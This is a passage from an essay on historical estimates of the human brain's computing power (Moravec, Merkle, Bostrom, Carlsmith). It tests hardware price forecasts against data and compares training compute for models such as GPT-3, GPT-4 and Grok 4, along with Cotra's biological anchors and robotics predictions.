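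Moravec used chess to check the 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent reason to choose a thirtieth over a three-hundredth, so the agreement is very weak evidence for the estimate. Chess programs on ordinary phones now play better than Deep Blue did and examine far fewer positions.

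### Energy and synapses

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, based an estimate on the brain's energy supply, starting from the cost of sending one pulse along a nerve fibre. In a fibre with an insulating sheath, the pulse jumps between gaps about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell has to charge up again. Treating the membrane as a capacitor of 9 × 10^-13 farads at 0.11 volts, Merkle got

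½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump.

If the brain uses 10 of its 25 watts for this, it can make 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. To turn jumps into operations at synapses, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. A person can recognise a picture in a tenth of a second. In that time a signal travels about 100 millimetres and can cross at most 100 synapses, at a millisecond each, so he allowed one synapse per millimetre. This step is weak because each neuron on the route also sends its pulse down side branches to many other synapses, so the real limit could be a good deal higher.

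Merkle compared the result with estimates from two other methods. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 pulses a second gave 10^16, while a retina calculation like Moravec's gave 10^12 to 10^14. He settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 as the low end of his range. For the high end he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the result, 2.5 × 10^17, to 10^17.

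Bostrom's and Merkle's estimates from synapse counts differ mainly because they assume different firing rates. With a more realistic average of one firing a second, Merkle's calculation gives 10^15 and Bostrom's gives 2.5 × 10^15.

### Carlsmith's survey of methods

The most thorough attempt is Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation is a single arithmetic step on numbers in a format like scientific notation.

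Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling how neurons signal to one another. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and neurons firing 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals reach synapses every second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal. He also allowed 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of the 10^11 neurons, to determine when it fires. Both parts fit in a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he thought learning probably did too.

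Carlsmith also tried starting from a task, as Moravec had. The neural network EfficientNet-B2 could sort photographs into a thousand categories using 10^9 FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so the equivalent rate is 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumed that human-level recognition needs 100 times as much computation and uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called these inputs "very made-up", and other reasonable guesses gave him anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

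Carlsmith objected that Moravec had left out much of what a retina does, such as anticipating movement and adjusting to different light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to a whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith put little trust in these numbers because the networks may well use more computation than the task requires. They are meant to reproduce what the retina's cells do, whether or not it is useful, whereas Moravec's program did what he thought the retina was for.

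Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and less might also do. He compared this to counting the bricks in one bridge, which does not tell a builder the smallest number needed.

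Work from 2025 and 2026 has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a hundredfold spread, as a "deliberately rough yardstick". The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the hardware needed to emulate a brain "radically uncertain" and cites a 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
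|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching neurons | 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up by neurons | 10^13 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy of nerve pulses | 2 × 10^15 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapses, 10 pulses a second | 10^16 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses, 100 signals a second | 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Models of signalling neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
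| Carlsmith, 2020 | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |

Better measurements would settle only some of this, because the methods answer different questions. A machine built to see as well as a person can leave out anything in the brain that doesn't affect the result, but emulating a particular brain requires copying its parts, and nobody knows whether that means neurons, synapses or individual molecules. This is why the 2008 range spans fifteen orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's question, how much computing power is enough to match the brain's performance, is the right one for a hardware-based forecast. Replacing the 10^12 of the 1970s with his 10^15 delays the date by fifteen years at the long-run rate.

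### What a million dollars bought in 1986

Moravec's original sum required a million MIPS for a million dollars by 1986, or $1 per MIPS. Moravec later published the prices and speeds of more than a hundred computers, so his own data can test the date. These are four machines from around that year:

| Computer | Price | MIPS | MIPS for a million dollars | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT XT-8, a cheap personal computer (1986) | $500 | 0.53 | 1,070 | 940 times |
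| Sun-3, a workstation (1986) | $10,000 | 2.05 | 205 | 4,900 times |
| Cray-2, a supercomputer (1985) | $10 million | 824 | 82 | 12,000 times |
| VAX 8650, a large minicomputer (1986) | $125,000 | 7.7 | 62 | 16,000 times |

Even with the cheapest machine, the forecast was off by a factor of almost a thousand. The cheapest computing in 1986 cost about $940 per MIPS, only slightly less than the $1,000 Moravec had thought he could pay in 1976.

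Prices had fallen, but more slowly than he had predicted and from a higher starting point than he had estimated. In his later data, the best buys near 1976 are a Prime minicomputer of 1973 and the Commodore PET of 1977, at around $25,000 per MIPS. His figure of $1,000 for roughly a KA-10's worth of computing was therefore about 25 times too low. He had predicted a thousandfold fall in ten years. From the PET to the XT-8 the price fell 27-fold in nine years, close to the rate he had seen in small computers up to 1974, which was tenfold every six years.

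Moravec's steady rate, a factor of ten every five years or 58 per cent a year, held up much better. In *The Progress of Computing*, an independent study, the economist Nordhaus (2001) finds that computer performance grew by an average of 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001. Starting from $25,000 per MIPS in 1976, Moravec's steady rate gives a price of $1 in 1998. A personal computer of 1997 in his table cost $8.40 per MIPS. If prices were halving every year by then, as he believed, a million dollars would have bought a million MIPS in about 2000, fourteen years late.

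Moravec's second forecast was far better. In his 1978 essay on space, he started from the price of supercomputers and expected human equivalence for $10 million by about 1998. By his account, the largest experimental supercomputers in 1998 did a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars, or roughly a million MIPS for $10 million, as he had forecast.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec estimated that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed the lack of growth in AI computing power to a fall in spending on each machine, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Funding had declined after the Vietnam war, and the number of research groups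 had grown. Researchers were also glad to have their own computers, even if these were no faster than the old shared ones.

His data support a milder version of this claim. The PDP-1 of 1960 ran at 0.12 MIPS and cost $150,000, and the Sun-3 of 1986 ran at 2 MIPS and cost $10,000. Speed wasn't quite frozen, since it rose about sixteenfold in 26 years. But each dollar bought some 250 times as much computing, and researchers used most of that gain to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. The $10 million budgets are hard to reconcile with the table, which lists the PDP-6 of 1964 at $300,000.

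Robin Hanson, an economist who commented on Moravec's article, asked whose computer was supposed to determine the rate of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, funders could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few people and dismissing the rest. Moravec answered that taking the machines away from 99 per cent of AI sites would give the remaining sites a hundredfold increase in computer power, putting them about seven years ahead, but would probably cost the field 90 per cent of its funding. He also doubted that so few people could do enough trial and error. In a simple model he made for Hanson, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers get adequate machines in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total computer budget get them in year 14 but have to make all the discoveries themselves.

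A few laboratories tried unusual hardware. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical trying to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop workstation delivered 20. The processors were arranged in a grid and communicated slowly except with their neighbours, a problem his sorting network of the 1970s would have avoided. The result was still discouraging for Moravec, who had once proposed connecting a million small computers.

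Hanson's other objection was stronger. Moravec's examples of progress keeping up with computer speed were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these subjects because they thought a lack of computing power held them back. They had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not help much with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. He granted that if a few researchers suddenly got computers that ran a hundred trillion operations a second, something else would hold them up.

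### The first machines past 10^13 and 10^14

Bostrom noted in a postscript that in 1998 the US Department of Energy ordered a computer from IBM that would do 10^13 operations a second, to be delivered in 2000 for $85 million. That speed was its theoretical maximum. Japan's Earth Simulator, which cost several hundred million dollars, was the first computer to pass 10^13 on the standard benchmark, in 2002. By 2004 Virginia Tech had reached the same speed for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. At that price, 10^12 operations a second cost about $600,000, close to the million dollars by 2003 that Moravec's 1978 figures implied.

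Bostrom expected a supercomputer to pass 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L did so in 2005 and had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October. The US government had bought it together with another large computer, reportedly for about $290 million. Bostrom expected 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, and by 2020 Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, had reached 4 × 10^17.

Ordinary buyers waited only a little longer. In the 1980s Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would do 10^13 operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020, as Carlsmith points out, a V100 graphics processor did up to 10^14 for about that price. Moravec's later prediction, of 10^14 in a $1,000 computer by about 2030, also came true early, when graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed that speed in the early 2020s. These chips reach such speeds only on large batches of low-precision arithmetic,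 but most AI programs now consist of such arithmetic.

Computers had therefore reached human equivalence in Moravec's sense by the early 2000s on his 1970s estimate, and by about 2020 on almost any mid-range estimate. No program available at either date could make the hardware think like a person.

### Running compute and training compute

The forecasters of the 1970s calculated running compute, the computation a system needs to act, but left out training compute, the computation used to produce the system through learning. Today's AI systems are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the network on an enormous number of examples and corrects the weights a little each time.

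GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took far more computation to train than it needs to run. It has 175 billion weights, and producing each piece of a word takes about two operations per weight, or 3.5 × 10^11 operations. At roughly the speed of human speech, about three pieces a second, it needs about 10^12 operations a second, the same figure that Moravec remembered from the 1970s for the whole brain. By the early 2000s, a million dollars bought a machine that could do enough arithmetic to run GPT-3. But training it required about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken the same machine ten thousand years.

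A similar sum for a person multiplies the brain's rate by the time spent growing up and learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Moravec's 1998 rate a person of thirty has used

10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 operations.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in 2025. How these compare with a human life depends heavily on the brain estimate:

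| Brain, operations per second | Thirty years of use | GPT-4's training compared | Grok 4's training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^21 | 20,000 times as much | 500,000 times as much |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 200 times | 5,000 times |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 times | 500 times |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | A fifth | 5 times |

The units match only roughly, since Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer and Epoch AI counts multiplications and additions. The comparison also makes the training methods look better than they are, because a language model is trained on trillions of words and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and thirty years of use does not include the computation that took.

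By 1998, Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on supercomputers, perhaps with a thousand times the power of the machine in the robot, and then copy the results into every robot. Companies now distribute AI systems this way. But he greatly underestimated the computing power that training would need. A computer with a thousand times his 10^14 operations per second would need more than six years to train GPT-4 and about 160 years to train Grok 4. He also kept basing his forecast dates on the price of only the computing power needed to run a program.

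Bostrom expected the software to come from brain science. He made what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 researchers would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to build on them. He thought that backpropagation, the usual method for correcting a network's weights, worked badly for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Companies now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. The method was already available in 1998, so at least in this case researchers lacked computing power and data rather than knowledge of how the cortex is wired.

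### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, added training compute to the forecast in a long draft report, usually called "biological anchors". She drew on his estimate of the computation needed to run a brain-like system, then estimated how much it might take to train one. Her lowest estimate was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, about 10^24 operations at 10^15 a second. Her highest was all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 operations. Between these she put several estimates based on how much more training neural networks need as they get larger.

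Cotra then projected the price of computing, the improvement in training methods and how much anyone would spend on a single system. These projections gave the year in which somebody could afford each possible requirement. She weighted the possibilities by how likely she found them and got a median date of around 2050. Forecasters using this method no longer have to assume that software will keep pace, because training uses computation to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Cotra still had to assume that some known kind of training would produce the right abilities.

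The best-known critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in 2021 that nobody can infer how much computation an AI will need from how much the brain uses, because the two work differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would forecast the arrival of artificial intelligence by asking when computers will use 20 watts. He thought Moravec had made the same mistake in his earlier forecast. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was most useful as a rough upper limit. He reasoned that training on the scale it estimated should eventually be enough even if nobody found a better method, and that a better method would only bring the date forward.

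Cotra's method has held up better than her date. A 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and the success of simply training larger systems, but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Karnofsky's defence of the estimate as an upper limit still holds, because an earlier arrival would not contradict it. Part of Yudkowsky's criticism also holds, because most readers came away with the median.

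The largest error was probably in how fast training methods improve. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two or three years. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 5, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 500. According to a reader's comment in *Open Thread 422*, a follow-up to the review, Cotra also guessed that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. At Moravec's long-run rate, that assumption alone delays the forecast by more than twelve years.

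### A KA-10 with 1.2 million weights

The rate of algorithmic progress supports McCarthy's belief that the field lacked ideas. If better methods halve the necessary computation every eight months, they reduce it by a factor of a million in about thirteen years, while hardware improving at Moravec's long-run rate would take thirty years to provide the same gain. But the same Epoch AI researchers found that using more computing power had contributed more than better methods to the improvement of language models. Researchers also found many of those methods by running experiments on fast machines, which is how Moravec had expected speed to help.

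McCarthy's stronger claim, that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level intelligence, is harder to defend. A KA-10's full memory could hold about 1.2 million 8-bit weights and nothing else. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research showed that language models with fewer than ten million weights can write simple children's stories in nearly perfect grammar if trained only on such stories. A model small enough to fit in a KA-10 could do something similar, but less well. At three instructions per weight, the machine would need about four seconds for each piece of a word, or ten at the makers' average speed. A 200-word story would take roughly 15 to 45 minutes.

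That would have been an astonishing demonstration in the 1970s, and the computer could have run it. So McCarthy was right that the machines of his time could do much more than anyone knew how to make them do. But nobody could have found the weights by training the model on that computer. Training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text. With half a billion pieces, a model of that size needs 3.6 × 10^15 operations, which would take a KA-10 at 1 MIPS more than a century.

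Writing children's stories also falls far short of human-level intelligence. As plain text, 1.2 million bytes hold about 200,000 words, so everything the system knew would have to fit into the space of one long novel. With a disk drive it could have had the 10^9 bits that Turing allowed, enough for 125 million weights at eight bits each. OpenAI released a language model of about that size in 2019, and it wrote fluent paragraphs that soon strayed from their subject. A much better method might get more out of so little memory, but nobody has found one in fifty years of looking.

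### Robots on time and late

Moravec also predicted what machines would do with their computing power. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected mass-produced general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. They would clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook meals from fresh ingredients. This would take about a billion operations a second, a thousand times the computing power of the robots of 1991. Robots that learned from reward and punishment would follow by 2020. By 2030 robots would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before acting, and might be as smart as monkeys. Machines that combined this ability with human-like reasoning would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

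The computers arrived on schedule, but the robots Moravec forecast did not. His chart *AI's Sudden Boil* shows AI researchers' machines reaching 1,000 MIPS, or a billion operations a second, in 2000. Most home robots sold between 2000 and 2010 were small vacuum cleaners that bumped into the furniture. Of all Moravec's forecasts, this one most clearly tests whether more powerful hardware brings the expected abilities, because he named the machine, the computing power and the decade, and got only the computing power right.

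Some of the other forecasts have come true in a different form. Engineers now routinely train robots in simulation, much as he described, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. Vision is no longer the obstacle it was for the Stanford rover, because programs recognise objects in photographs and video very well. Handling objects is harder. In late 2026 households still cannot buy a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar house, find the bathroom and clean it reliably, though demonstrations improve each year.

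Reasoning and language arrived before capable robots, whereas Moravec had expected them to come last, combined with such robots. Language models now write and test sizeable programs, translate, answer difficult examination questions and help prove new theorems, but they still make mistakes that a careful person would not, especially in long, unsupervised work. In 1991 Moravec attributed the brain's advantage in seeing and moving to hundreds of millions of years of evolution, compared with perhaps a hundred thousand years for abstract thought. He was right that reasoning is easier for a machine, but his timetable did not reflect this.

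Whether any of this amounts to human-level intelligence depends on the definition, but a system that surpasses most mathematicians and can't reliably load a dishwasher doesn't meet the usual ones. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a debate in which most people expect artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities, between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Those who expect it later mostly think the current approach will fail.
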